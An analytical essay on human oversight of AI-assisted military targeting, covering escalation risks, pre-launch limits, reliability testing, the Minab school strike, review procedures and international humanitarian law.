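Critics of fast targeting say that approval, besides adding time or saving lives, also leads a commander to consider whether to attack at all. Talbert calls the loss of this choice the "triage trap". In his example, aircraft have only minutes of fuel left when the software highlights one building. The commander can approve an attack on it or let the aircraft go home. She never sees the two other buildings that the software ranked lower, or the doubts an analyst might have raised about all three.

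Talbert distinguishes this from automation bias, since a commander cannot misjudge options she never sees. It can happen even if the highlighted building is a lawful target and the software has made no mistake. For example, a strike near a border might bring a neighbouring country into the war, and a ranking by military value would not show that risk. Talbert worries that recommendations may lead commanders to order strikes they would otherwise have skipped. Chris Cole of Drone Wars goes further in Computer Weekly, arguing that faster targeting will inevitably mean more civilian casualties. That is too strong, since in some fights a faster strike hits the target before it drives into a town. But his worry fits the opening attack on Iran, where staff had saved hours on the lists and got less time for checking.

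Supporters of delegation can reply that human judgement is often bad. Ramos, a former US Army Ranger on the other side of the debate, gives an example that supports their case. In August 2009 he was leading a platoon through its twentieth hour of fighting in the Afghan mountains. Intercepted radio calls, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that enemies were approaching. He authorised his men to fire, but they hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He thinks software might have detected a contradiction between the reports.

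He still wants a person to decide. In a city street, he argues, a crouching child may be playing, hiding or planting a bomb, and telling these apart requires an understanding of intent that AI structurally lacks. The example is persuasive for today's systems, but his claim that no AI could ever do this is harder to support, and people in his own story fail at it too. A fair comparison would show soldiers and software the same scenes and count the errors each makes. That would measure how well each recognizes what is happening, but not which has better reasons for holding fire.

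### Could two automated forces start a war?

Speed is also dangerous when both sides automate. Queen Mary University of London's *Britain's plan for defence AI risks the ethical and legal integrity* describes a "flash war", in which a false warning or a sensor error sets off an escalation too fast for anyone to stop.

A simple model shows when this could happen. Suppose one side's system fires two missiles by mistake, and each side answers every attack within 30 seconds with *r* times as many missiles as it just received. After *k* answers, the latest attack has 2 × *r*ᵏ missiles. If *r* is 1.5, the tenth answer comes within five minutes and has about 115 missiles, bringing the total fired by both sides to more than 300. Leaders who need five minutes to get to a telephone would not learn of the mistake until the war had begun. If *r* is 0.8, the exchange dies out after three or four answers.

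Real forces do not follow a fixed ratio, and no war is known to have begun this way. But the model still shows that what matters is whether the automated weapons can hit back. An interceptor that destroys an incoming missile gives the other side nothing to retaliate against, so *r* is close to zero. A system that also attacks the launcher, which is across the border and has a crew beside it, can keep the exchange going. A commander could let the interceptors fire without approval but require it for attacks on launchers. She could also cap the number of missiles the system may fire before someone renews its permission.

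Delay has helped in at least one crisis. On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellite data indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would not begin with so few missiles and partly because ground radar showed nothing. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the warning. An automatic response system would have needed its own way to check the satellite data against the radar.

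Automation may also calm a crisis. Leaders who trust their missile defences have less reason to strike first, and they may react less strongly to losing a drone than to losing a pilot. It is hard to say whether automation does more to calm crises or to worsen them, and this probably differs between interceptors and weapons that search for targets on the other side's territory.

### Limits that people set before launch

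When an attack is too fast for people to approve each strike, they can still control the weapon by setting limits beforehand on the type of target, the area and the time. War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* notes that automated air defences work alone only within narrow limits of this kind. People can also recall a weapon if they have a communications link to it.

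Limiting the *type of target* works best when shape alone can identify the target, as with a radar station or a tank. "Infantry", one of the categories the Saker Scout can strike, is much harder to identify, because a soldier who is wounded or surrendering may look the same to a camera as one who is fighting. The instruction in the 2024 test, to destroy everything, hardly limited the type of target. It relied on only Russian soldiers being in that part of the front.

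The *area* and the *time* limit how many wrong objects the weapon can meet. Suppose that a drone searches for military lorries and wrongly matches one in every 1,000 civilian vehicles it sees. If it passes *m* civilian vehicles, the chance that it attacks one of them is

1 − (1 − 0.001)ᵐ

That is about 18 per cent for 200 vehicles and 2 per cent for 20. The launch crew can therefore cut the risk to a ninth without changing the software, by sending the drone to a road that civilians have left or by shortening its search from an hour to a few minutes. A short search also keeps the crew's information current, since a yard that is empty at six in the morning may be full of people at nine.

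An area limit works only if the drone can determine its location. On 7 May 2026, two Ukrainian drones aimed at a Russian oil facility hit one in Latvia, a NATO member. Ukraine blamed Russian electronic interference. The Financial Times reports that the Latvian military was also discussing a theory that jamming had confused the drones and that they had then locked on to the wrong oil facility by themselves. If so, they identified the right type of target, but in the wrong country. Terrain images like those in the Zaporizhzhia drone can help a drone navigate when satellite signals are jammed, if the landscape has not changed much since the pictures were taken.

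*Recall*, or stopping a weapon after it has been activated, is the control people most easily overestimate. The crew of a Patriot battery can switch it back to manual mode because they are sitting next to it. A drone that has lost its link, or was built without an antenna, cannot receive an order to stop. Its crew can prepare for that by setting a timer, after which the drone lands or destroys itself over open ground. But if they learn one minute after launch that there is a school in the search area, they cannot call the drone off.

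### How many tests a reliable weapon needs

With nobody to approve the attack, trust has to rest on testing. The previous example with 300 correct labels follows from a general rule. If a weapon fails in a share *p* of all trials, and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e⁻ⁿᵖ

For 95 per cent confidence, testers find the failure rate *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance. Setting e⁻ⁿᵖ equal to 0.05 gives *np* = ln 20, or about 3. After *n* trials without a failure, testers can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/*n*. Showing that it is no higher than 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials in a row without a failure.

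If it fails once or twice, the testers need not start again, but they need more trials:

| Failures seen in the test | Trials needed to support 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 470 | 4,700 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 | 63,000 |

Combat records rarely come close. Even if all nine of Patriot's interceptions in 2003 succeeded, they only support a failure rate below about 28 per cent. (For so few trials, the exact formula gives a slightly lower figure than 3/*n*.)

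At a rate of 1 in 1,000, an army that launched 10,000 such weapons could still expect up to ten wrong attacks. Testers must also be clear about what they are counting. A drone that wrongly matches one civilian vehicle in 1,000 will fail on far more than one flight in 1,000 if it passes 200 such vehicles per flight.

The 3,000 trials have to resemble the conditions of the war. If 2,700 of them take place in dry summer fields and 300 in snow, having no failures supports a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000 for that mixture, but only 1 in 100 for snow. Ten flights past the same parked lorry also don't count as ten independent trials. The enemy makes this harder by looking for conditions the testers left out. In a training exercise Talbert describes, surveillance software missed a man leaving a hotel because he lowered his head and wore a simple disguise. An analyst who rewound the video recognised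 him by his uneven walk.

The software must also stay the same. Suppose a test range can run 50 realistic trials a day and the developers release a new version every month. Each version then gets 1,500 trials, enough to support an error rate of 1 in 500. Sometimes engineers can show that a change, say to the battery monitor, cannot affect how the drone recognises targets. This is very difficult after they retrain the recognition model, because training may alter its response to any image. Yet an army under attack will want to retrain constantly to fix new problems, and each update discards part of the evidence that the weapon is safe.

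A computer can simulate 3,000 attacks in an afternoon, and Vadym Kushnikov of the Kharkiv Aviation Institute told Kramer that the Zaporizhzhia drone had trained in virtual reality. But for simulated attacks, the rule describes only the weapon's failure rate in the simulator. Developers still need real trials, though perhaps fewer, to find out how well the simulator predicts failures outside it.

Supporters of delegation may rightly object that nobody demands 3,000 faultless decisions from a human pilot. If testing showed that pilots strike the wrong object once in 100 attacks, a machine with a proven rate of 1 in 500 would be an improvement. That comparison requires measuring the pilots' error rate in the same conditions. Average error rates also don't show that a thousand copies of one program may all make the same mistake on the same morning, when the enemy first tries a new kind of camouflage,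 whereas pilots make different mistakes.

### Anthropic's refusal and the Pentagon's terms

The argument about reliability became a public dispute in early 2026, when the Pentagon was renegotiating its contract with Anthropic, whose model Claude was then part of Maven. Anthropic argued that current AI models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and it also objected to mass surveillance. Lewis-Kraus reports in *Как Project Maven внедрил ИИ в цепочку поражения целей*, a New Yorker article in Russian translation, that the company therefore refused to let the Pentagon use its products for every lawful purpose. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded by declaring Anthropic a threat to the supply chain. The resulting ban did not take effect at once, and the bombing of Iran began 12 hours later.

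Anthropic's claim concerns current models, so it is narrower than a moral objection to autonomous weapons. The difficulty of testing these models gives it some support. Testers can at least list the conditions in which a vision model must recognise propane tanks, but a language model accepts almost any text or picture, so the list has no obvious end. Language models also sometimes make things up, which does less harm in a draft that an analyst reads than in an order that a weapon carries out. But a refusal by Anthropic does little to slow the spread of autonomous drones, since the Zaporizhzhia drone reportedly needed only a computer that costs a few hundred dollars.

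The Pentagon's demand for all lawful uses raised the separate question of who decides how a model is used. The Pentagon has a good case. A government, unlike a supplier, answers to courts and voters for how it fights. A commander also cannot base plans on a tool whose maker may forbid a particular use in the middle of a war. Cole and Wilkinson report that British officials have a similar worry about American "kill switches". But permission to use a model lawfully does not make the model reliable. If Anthropic was right about the error rate, the Pentagon would have needed to keep Claude out of fully autonomous weapons whatever the contract allowed. Anthropic's objection would no longer apply if a later model passed enough realistic tests, but the disagreement about who decides would remain.

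## What would make human oversight work at this pace?

An officer who reviews a model's output needs time and good evidence, and somebody has to act on what she finds, no matter who decides how an armed force may use the model. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) relays a CNN report based on three people familiar with the matter. They said that before the Minab strike, the Pentagon's platform for developing targets carried alerts that some old records needed re-checking, and that commanders set the alerts aside because they wanted to move quickly. Two of CNN's sources said this contributed directly to the strike on the school, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. American officials neither confirmed nor denied the account.

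This account seems to conflict with Bloomberg's report that some staff expected Maven to warn them about old intelligence. Both accounts may be true if the alerts appeared in the platform where staff prepared the targets but not in Maven, or if commanders saw the alerts and later reviewers did not. In either case, a proposal for better oversight has to work when the commander is in a hurry.

### A minimum time for each review

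A headquarters can turn the calculation of minutes per nomination around. It fixes how long each review must take, and accepts only as many nominations as its reviewers can handle:

daily cap = reviewers × minutes available ÷ average minimum time

The minimum can depend on the danger to civilians, as in this invented example:

| Kind of target | Share of nominations | Minimum review |
|---|---|---|
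| Vehicle in open country, on live video | 50% | 2 minutes |
| Military site far from homes | 30% | 15 minutes |
| Person, or building with civilians nearby | 20% | 60 minutes |

A review takes 17.5 minutes on average, so ten desks staffed around the clock can review about 820 nominations a day. If every nomination needed the full hour, they could review only 240.

The real cap has to be somewhat lower, because nominations arrive in bursts. In the standard model of a queue at a single desk, with random arrivals and reviews that average 15 minutes, a nomination waits an hour on average if the desk is busy 80 per cent of the time, and almost five hours if it is busy 95 per cent of the time. Waits are shorter when several desks share a queue, but they still rise sharply as the desks approach full capacity.

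These minimums would slow a planned campaign only modestly. At the average of 340 targets a day in Iran, five desks could keep to them. But reviewing the opening day's 1,000 targets would take ten desks a little over four days if each target needed an hour. Planners who had to strike sooner could have added desks or left some targets for later. A long minimum would rule out attacking a rocket launcher that drives off after five minutes, unless it qualified for the shortest review.

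Planners under pressure will be tempted to move targets into a class with a shorter review. If they move half of the buildings and people in the example to the 15-minute class, the cap rises from about 820 to 1,100 without adding reviewers. They can also do this by mistake. The database listed the Minab school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, so a rule that relied on the database might have given the school the shorter review.

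A minimum time also doesn't ensure that anyone checks anything. An officer can leave an entry open for 15 minutes while she deals with another one, and the Navy personnel who searched sonar scans accepted more than a fifth of the false marks even though they had time to spare. The minimum is useful mainly because it removes one reason to skip a check.

At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to require operators to review each AI-generated target carefully at each stage of the targeting cycle, but they do not say how long a careful review takes. If each review took 15 minutes, three would take 45 minutes per target, and the second and third would add little if all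 three reviewers read the same record. It may be better to spend that time on one review with a recent image.

### Giving people the riskiest cases

Reviewers who cannot examine every target can concentrate on the most doubtful ones or those where a mistake would cause the most harm. Whether this helps depends on how well someone can identify those targets beforehand.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 nominations are wrong. Reviewers have time either to look quickly at all of them, catching 40 per cent of the errors, or to check 200 carefully, catching 80 per cent of the errors in those 200. With the quick look, they find 20 errors. If they carefully check 200 nominations chosen at random, they find only 8 on average, because most of the errors are in the other 800. Careful checking beats the quick look only if the sorting puts more than half of all the errors into the 200 nominations that people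 check.

Before the attack on Iran, according to CNN's account, staff updated the records of mobile and more threatening targets first and left fixed sites, including the school, largely unverified. This makes military sense, since a launcher's recorded position goes out of date within hours and a missed launcher can kill American soldiers. But it ranks targets by their danger to the attacker, and a fixed site can still change from a barracks to a school. Much of the intelligence behind the war's opening targets was more than ten years old. Ranking sites by the age of their records and the number of people nearby would probably have moved the school up the list.

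Software can sort out which cases need human review in seconds, but the sorting is likely to be based on the software's own confidence, so a person would never see the errors it makes confidently. If a classifier labels a crane "launcher, 95 per cent", nobody checks it. A site whose military classification everyone trusts would also go unchecked. An enemy who learns what the software treats as routine can also make a deception look routine.

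Reviewers can guard against this by also checking random entries from the other pile. If they use 20 of their 200 daily checks this way, they will have checked 300 entries after 15 days. If all 300 are correct, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 in 100 of the unchecked entries are wrong, provided their checks reliably find errors. Finding several errors would show the sorting does not work, but after 15 days of war many of the strikes would already have happened.

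### Comparing the target with other data

Military experts described the usual order of checks in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. People review the targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice an anomaly, they can ask for computer vision to compare satellite images in detail for changes. The experts did not know whether anyone had asked for this at Minab.

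This order relies first on people, who are scarce, and uses the fast software only if a person already suspects something. A headquarters could reverse it by having software compare older and newer images of every target and send the targets that have changed to a person. The software could also search a public map for schools and clinics near the coordinates. Some targeting experts hope for an automated comparison with services such as Google Maps, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

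These checks will raise many false alarms, but they can still save a lot of time. Suppose 5 of 1,000 targets are really civilian sites, and the check flags 80 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the rest. It then flags about 50 military sites and 4 civilian ones, so one civilian site would go unexamined. At 15 minutes each, one person can examine all 54 flagged sites in under 14 hours, whereas examining all 1,000 targets would take 250 hours.

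After the Minab strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which relays a Bloomberg report. The system can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. The military has also added more open-source intelligence and strengthened the procedure for updating planned targets before a strike. Fakti.bg's *US used AI in Minab school strike that killed 175*, also relaying Bloomberg, says Palantir built some of the tools to find gaps that human reviewers had missed.

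Neither account gives an error rate for the new tools. Whether they would have caught the school depends on what they compare the record with:

| Source for the check | Independent of the old record? | How it can still miss a school |
|---|---|---|
| Recent satellite image | Yes | It shows walls and a playground, but not always what the building is for |
| Public map | Usually | Nobody has marked the school |
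| No-strike list | Partly | Nobody has updated the list |
| Analysts' notes in other databases | Often | The databases are not connected |
| Second AI model reading the same record | No | It repeats the mistake |

At Minab, connecting the databases might have been enough, because an analyst had recorded changes at the site in 2019. But The Decoder reports that at least two intelligence databases have never been linked to the authoritative one, MIDB. MIDB dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some of its target data were 10 or 20 years old. The newer system, MARS, does not solve this by itself, because an old record moved into it is still out of date. Straight Arrow News writes that the outdated intelligence on Iran came from both systems.

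Maven cannot correct the authoritative databases either. If an analyst responds to a flag by removing a school from today's list, but nobody corrects the original record, the school can return on the next list. Every flag that proves right therefore needs to go to someone who has the authority to change the record and a deadline for doing it.

The enemy can also exploit public data. Anyone can edit some online maps, so an army could mark its command post as a clinic. If the software automatically removed sites marked as clinics from the target list, the trick would work every time. Pentagon officials say Maven does not remove targets by itself, which leaves that judgement to a person but also lets a commander dismiss the warning.

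Palantir makes both the system and the tools that check it, so the Pentagon should have someone else test the tools. The testers could choose several hundred buildings whose use changed years ago, give the tools the old records and count how many of the changes the tools find. They would also need to include buildings whose use had not changed, to measure false alarms. The test would take weeks but would not delay any strike.

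Palantir now emphasises civilian protection in its sales pitch, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026), but the record of an earlier version of Maven gives that pitch little support. In *Maven's dawn*, an analysis for Airwars, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that the early use of Maven in Somalia reduced harm to civilians. Airwars documented 64 strikes attributed to American forces in the two years before Maven arrived in December 2017 and 153 in the two years after, according to Banner and Backbone's newsletter *This Week in Palantalk* (2026). Documented civilian deaths rose from at least 25 to at least 79, or from about 0.4 to about 0.5 per strike.

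These numbers do not show that Maven caused the increase. In the same period, the United States loosened its targeting rules, let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes and used more private contractors. The comparison also doesn't cover the tools built after Minab. But a company that claims its software protects civilians needs better evidence than this.

### What the reviewer sees, and when

In the aircraft experiments, people had to give their own answer before they saw the machine's. Targeting software could require the same by showing the analyst an unmarked picture and having her record what she sees before it shows her the label. If her answer and the label differ, a second person would look at the picture. The software would also save her first answer, so that her superiors could later check how often it had been right when she deferred to the label.

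Neither the West Point experiment nor the Navy's varied the order, so they do not show how much this would help.

This method cannot help people find targets, because nobody can look through all the imagery without the software. An analyst confirming a target may also be able to guess the software's answer before she gives her own, if she knows that it shows her only pictures it has labelled as tanks. To prevent this, the system would need to mix in pictures it had not labelled as tanks. If these made up a third of the total, she would have 50% more pictures to check.

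Displaying the age and source of each record is much easier, but the alerts before the Iran campaign show its limits. One of CNN's sources said of the data on the school, "It was obviously old info". A commander also learns little from a warning that appears on a large share of the list. The software could instead hold back each planned target until somebody attaches an image from, say, the past 30 days. A commander could still override this in an emergency, but she would have to give a reason for each target, which for 400 targets would take longer than dismissing 400 alerts at once. Clouds or a shortage of satellites might delay some images by days, and a reviewer could still fail to recognise a school in a recent image.

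A commander can't learn from either measure how many errors her staff catch, but she can find out by planting some. Airport security software already inserts images of weapons into the scans of real bags and records whether the screener notices. A targeting headquarters could likewise insert target nominations it knows are wrong, such as a school listed under its old military label.

If 20 of 1,000 nominations a day are planted errors, they use about 2 per cent of the review time. If reviewers catch 14 of the 20 on the first day, their true detection rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 48 and 85 per cent. After five days, with 70 of 100 caught, the range narrows to between 60 and 78 per cent. The commander can use the result to set the pace. If the rate falls to 40 per cent when reviews take two minutes, she knows that the faster pace lets more errors through. She should also track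 how many correct nominations the reviewers reject, since a staff that rejects everything would catch every planted error.

The planted errors have to be as hard to spot as real ones, or the headquarters will overestimate its reviewers. This is difficult because the errors that matter most are the ones nobody has thought of. A worse danger is that a planted nomination could slip through and lead to an attack on a real school. The software would have to remove every planted entry before it could reach a firing unit, and someone would have to test that safeguard thoroughly. It would be safer to run the test only in exercises or, if the reviewers could not see the location, to use invented coordinates at sea with pictures from elsewhere.

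### Practice, refusal and stopping

Kahn argues that armed forces are unusually well placed to manage these risks because they control how their people train and which procedures they follow. An army can make its soldiers spend a week practising with faulty software, which a hospital could not easily do with its doctors.

Better training than the Patriot crews received in 2003 would include days when the software makes errors that look like normal output, and trainees would learn afterwards what they missed. Rosen and Anderson-Samways would also train the commanders who rely on the output and the technicians who maintain the system. The commanders may need it most, since at Minab they reportedly had the warnings. Training adds no delay during an attack. But trainees learn to expect errors in an exercise, and they may relax again after weeks of correct output in a war.

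A reviewer who notices an error must also be able to stop the strike without harming her career. If her superiors count how many nominations she clears per shift, every refusal makes her look slow. A headquarters could count refusals separately and have someone outside the chain of command examine a sample. Planted errors would help here too, because a reviewer who rejects one is known to be right. With these protections, cautious officers will reject some good targets, and some enemies will escape. A refusal will also have little effect if a commander can add the target again an hour later.

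American doctrine already includes an optional step called *target vetting*, which checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. According to The Decoder, a former senior intelligence official considers it unthinkable to skip this step on the first day of a new campaign, but it is unclear whether anyone started it before the attack on Iran. Making vetting compulsory for planned strikes would be a small rule change, though it could become a formality if too few people carry it out.

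The commentary *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) points out that no rule requires the Pentagon to pause, order an independent audit and publish an account after a strike causes grave civilian harm. Its case for one is stronger if the pause is narrow. Stopping the whole campaign after Minab might have given Iran time to recover and put American forces at risk. A commander could instead have suspended attacks on fixed sites with old records while continuing to strike missile launchers and recently checked bases. Some people at the Pentagon reportedly knew within hours that American forces had hit the school, so such a pause could have begun the same day. An enemy could try to trigger a pause with a false report of dead civilians, so the rule would need a quick first assessment by someone outside the unit that fired.

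### Who is left to do the checking

All of this work requires staff, and the United States now has fewer of them. The Pentagon once assigned about 200 personnel to civilian protection, including roughly 30 at a specialist centre, according to Straight Arrow News. After the cuts, most commands had no more than one adviser. Central Command later refilled a handful of the nine posts it had lost. In *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026), current and former officials said the programme would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed over the previous year. Some of them had worked in the programme and had reason to think well of it, but mapping where civilians live before an attack is a plausible way to avoid hitting them.

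Targeting specialists were already scarce in 2017, when Jack Shanahan, the now-retired general who led Project Maven, could barely find people to fill the posts, The Decoder reports. He called targeting a moribund career field that had withered over two decades of counterterrorism. He also said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence.

Testing the software requires different skills, and in 2026 the Pentagon appeared short of those too. A Royal Australian Air Force summary of lessons from the Iran campaign cites experts' warnings that the Pentagon lacks the workforce, testing infrastructure and evaluation processes to verify fast-changing AI systems independently, though it gives no numbers. In section 1533 of the defence act for 2026, Congress ordered a team to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want more money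 for testing in the meantime, including for simulated "military ranges" that test decision support under time pressure. They also want the software to keep logs that people can read, so that testers can trace errors afterwards.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco recommend sending data and evaluation teams to the combatant commands. Testers could then measure error rates where the weather, the terrain and the enemy's tricks change, instead of relying on a test range at home. But they would also answer to the commander who wants the software to work. Maven had 20,000 active users by 2025, so a few small teams could check only a fraction of its use. The Pentagon office that the two researchers want to fund the teams became the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026, though the department said its mission did not change.

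### Handlers instead of users

Even a well-staffed test office may be unable to explain why a learned system produced a given output. In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026), a philosopher of technology in war, proposes that people treat such systems the way soldiers treat combat dogs. A handler cannot see into her dog's mind, but after months of working with the dog she can often sense when it is about to misbehave. Wood thinks trust depends more on this familiarity than on understanding the mechanism. People also trust one another without seeing how the other thinks.

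In his scheme, the future handler joins while developers are still training the system. She learns what data they use, watches it make mistakes and tries to trick it. Before an attack, she judges whether the conditions resemble those in which it has failed, and she must halt the strike if the danger to civilians is too great. Afterwards, she helps the technicians find out what went wrong and has a say in any retraining. Most of the extra time is spent before the war. In the field, her trained instinct is supposed to be faster than checking the data.

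Wood says the comparison with dogs fails in several ways. A fault in networked software can affect many weapons at once, whereas a dog's mistakes are its own. The handler also has to learn different warning signs, because software errs from bad training data, jamming or programming faults rather than fear or excitement. She may also grow too attached to the machine. Wood cites a 2009 report of a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a disabled robot. He suggests pairing the handler with the program and loading it into replaceable machines, so that she keeps the same partner when a machine is lost.

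Wood presents the scheme as a sketch and offers no experiment that tests it. Its weakest part is the reliance on gut feeling. People develop reliable instincts when situations resemble one another and they soon learn whether they were right. A drone pilot who watches 50 attacks a week on the same stretch of front may have both conditions, but a reviewer in a headquarters who never learns who was in the house has neither. Wood accepts that familiarity does not automatically make someone better at predicting behaviour, and that handlers also need some technical knowledge. Familiarity may even weaken oversight, because people become less careful with automation that has long been right.

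Unlike a dog, software may change without its handler noticing. If developers retrain the recognition model every month, each update makes part of her experience out of date, even though the screen looks the same. Maven's 20,000 users also can't all take part in its training. At Minab, even a handler who knew Maven very well would have had no reason for suspicion, because Maven behaved normally and the error was in the record.

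The idea therefore suits a small drone unit better than a targeting headquarters, and it would be fairly easy to test in a drone unit. Developers could let half of a group of operators watch the software being trained and try to break it, while the other half took the usual course. Both halves would then see several hundred new pictures and predict which ones the software would get wrong. If the first half did clearly better, the developers could repeat the test a month later, after a software update that nobody had explained to the operators.

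## What does the law ask of the human, and who answers for an error?

Wood's handler would have to halt a strike that put civilians in too much danger. People who plan and approve attacks already have a similar duty under international humanitarian law. But the law does not specify how long a check should take, and lawyers disagree about how much checking a force must do when it has chosen to move fast.

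### Verifying, weighing and cancelling

The main rules are in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. The United States, Israel, Iran and Turkey have not ratified the protocol, but customary law binds them to much the same duties.

People who plan or decide on an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is military. *Feasible* means practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military ones. If they are still unsure whether a person is a civilian, they must treat him as one. If they are unsure whether a school or house is being used for military purposes, they must presume that it isn't. The Pentagon long disputed that it was bound by such a presumption, but it added a similar one to its law-of-war manual in 2023.

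No treaty expresses doubt as a percentage. If a reviewer knows only that a list is 90 per cent accurate, the next name has a one in ten chance of being wrong, and lawyers could disagree over whether that counts as doubt. They would have less room to disagree if a recent photograph could have shown whether the name was right, because the reviewer would then have had a feasible way to verify it.

The attackers must also judge *proportionality*. They may not attack if they expect the harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Software can estimate how many people are in a building, but no formula converts deaths into military advantage. A fixed limit on civilian deaths speeds up approval by skipping that comparison. Under a limit of 20, like the one The New York Times reported from Gaza, an officer could approve a strike he expects to kill 15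 civilians, whether the target is a brigade commander or a new recruit. Killing 15 civilians to reach the recruit may well be excessive.

Finally, people must cancel or suspend an attack if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. A crew whose drone sends back no pictures has little chance of noticing either. Article 57 also requires "constant care" to spare civilians, so a commander can hardly escape the duty by choosing a weapon that she cannot watch or recall. She arguably has to compensate beforehand by setting tighter limits on where and for how long the weapon can operate.

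### Does "feasible" shrink when a force hurries?

Suppose a commander orders strikes on 1,000 buildings within a day. Her ten review desks then have 14.4 minutes for each building, but a proper check takes an hour. If the desks use those 14.4 minutes well, has the force done everything feasible?

Lawyers who answer yes can point to the definition, which includes military circumstances such as surprise. An enemy who survives the first day may disperse his missiles and fire them on the second. The law does not require an army to fight slowly or to employ as many analysts as a richer one. Courts also judge commanders by what they knew at the time. After the Second World War, an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of wantonly destroying northern Norway, because he could honestly have believed, wrongly, that Soviet troops were about to pursue him.

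Lawyers who answer no can point out that the duty falls on those who *plan* an attack as well as on those who carry it out. The reviewer could not create more time, but the commander could have spread the strikes over several days, or begun with the missile sites and left the warehouses for later. On this view, she cannot excuse a lack of checking by pointing to the pace she set. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the war crimes prosecutor took a related position, writing that a commander must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence on targets.

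New software may make more checks feasible. A force with a tool that compares old and new satellite images in seconds can hardly argue that it had no time to compare them.

Each answer is right for some attacks. When a missile is arriving, the enemy determines the timing, and the operator can do only what a few seconds allow. When a force attacks fixed sites on a day it has chosen, planners should have to show, for each kind of target, what they would have lost by waiting. That might be easy for a missile launcher, but it would be hard for a building that nobody had checked in years. The UN mission took the stricter view of Minab when it found that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target.

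### What the American directive covers

The Pentagon's standard for autonomous weapons, set in Directive 3000.09, is "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes a 2018 government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term because no single level of judgement suits every context. According to Just Security, the United States told the United Nations in 2016 that the wording was deliberately vague for this reason. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping the ambiguous phrase when it revised the directive.

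A person can meet the standard by deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, with appropriate care and within the law of war.

Other parts of the directive are more concrete. Three senior officials must approve a covered weapon before formal development and again before troops receive it, although the deputy secretary can waive this for an urgent military need. Testers must try the weapon against an enemy who adapts. If the weapon can't complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended, it must stop or ask the operator before continuing. If machine learning changes how the weapon operates, testers must evaluate it again.

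But the U.S. Department of Defense excludes "systems that are not weapon systems" from the directive, so software that nominates a building for a cruise missile does not need the senior review required for a drone that searches for lorries by itself. The law of war and other Pentagon policies still apply to that software, including the targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026. The doctrine calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions made with AI but does not supply them, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. It is also unclear how the directive would classify AI agents that plan an operation and then carry out some of its steps.

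The White House had given the Pentagon until early September to update the directive and told it to review the new version every year. In mid-September, Oliverio still described the 2023 version as the Pentagon's rule, and no revised text appears to have come out since. The Pentagon must tell Congress's defence committees about any change within 30 days, so they may learn of one before the public does.

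Congress may extend the standard to decision-support systems. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the Senate's draft defence bill would bar the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". The draft does not specify what that judgement would involve.

### Judgement and control in a few seconds

Campaigners and many governments prefer a different standard, *meaningful human control*, which the British organisation Article 36 proposed in 2013. Its supporters usually want the user to understand how the weapon behaves, know the situation she uses it in, and be able to limit its actions. In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), the international coalition Stop Killer Robots calls users' functional understanding of a system a key component. It also argues that nobody can be meaningfully responsible for a weapon without meaningful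 control over it.

"Meaningful" is no more precise than "appropriate", and some governments mix the two ideas. Britain's defence ministry describes meaningful human control "through context-appropriate human involvement", according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site. But an official who applies the American "appropriate" standard can look mainly at the decision to use the weapon, whereas control also depends on what the user knows and can still change.

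No court has applied either standard to an approval given in seconds. The table gives a plausible reading of each.

| Approval | Appropriate levels of human judgment | Meaningful human control |
|---|---|---|
| Air-defence operator accepts a missile identification in 10 seconds | Probably met, if her commander chose the mode and area with care and the Army trained her well | Possibly met, if limits on targets and area are tight and she can interrupt the system |
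| Reviewer approves a building in 86 seconds from an old record | The directive does not cover the software | Not met, unless she can see other evidence and refuse |
| Crew launches a drone that picks its own target and has no radio link | Could be met, if the drone passed its tests and reviews | Met only if the crew know who is in the area and the search is short |

Her click shows only that she approved the strike on the building. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told members of Congress in September that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control."

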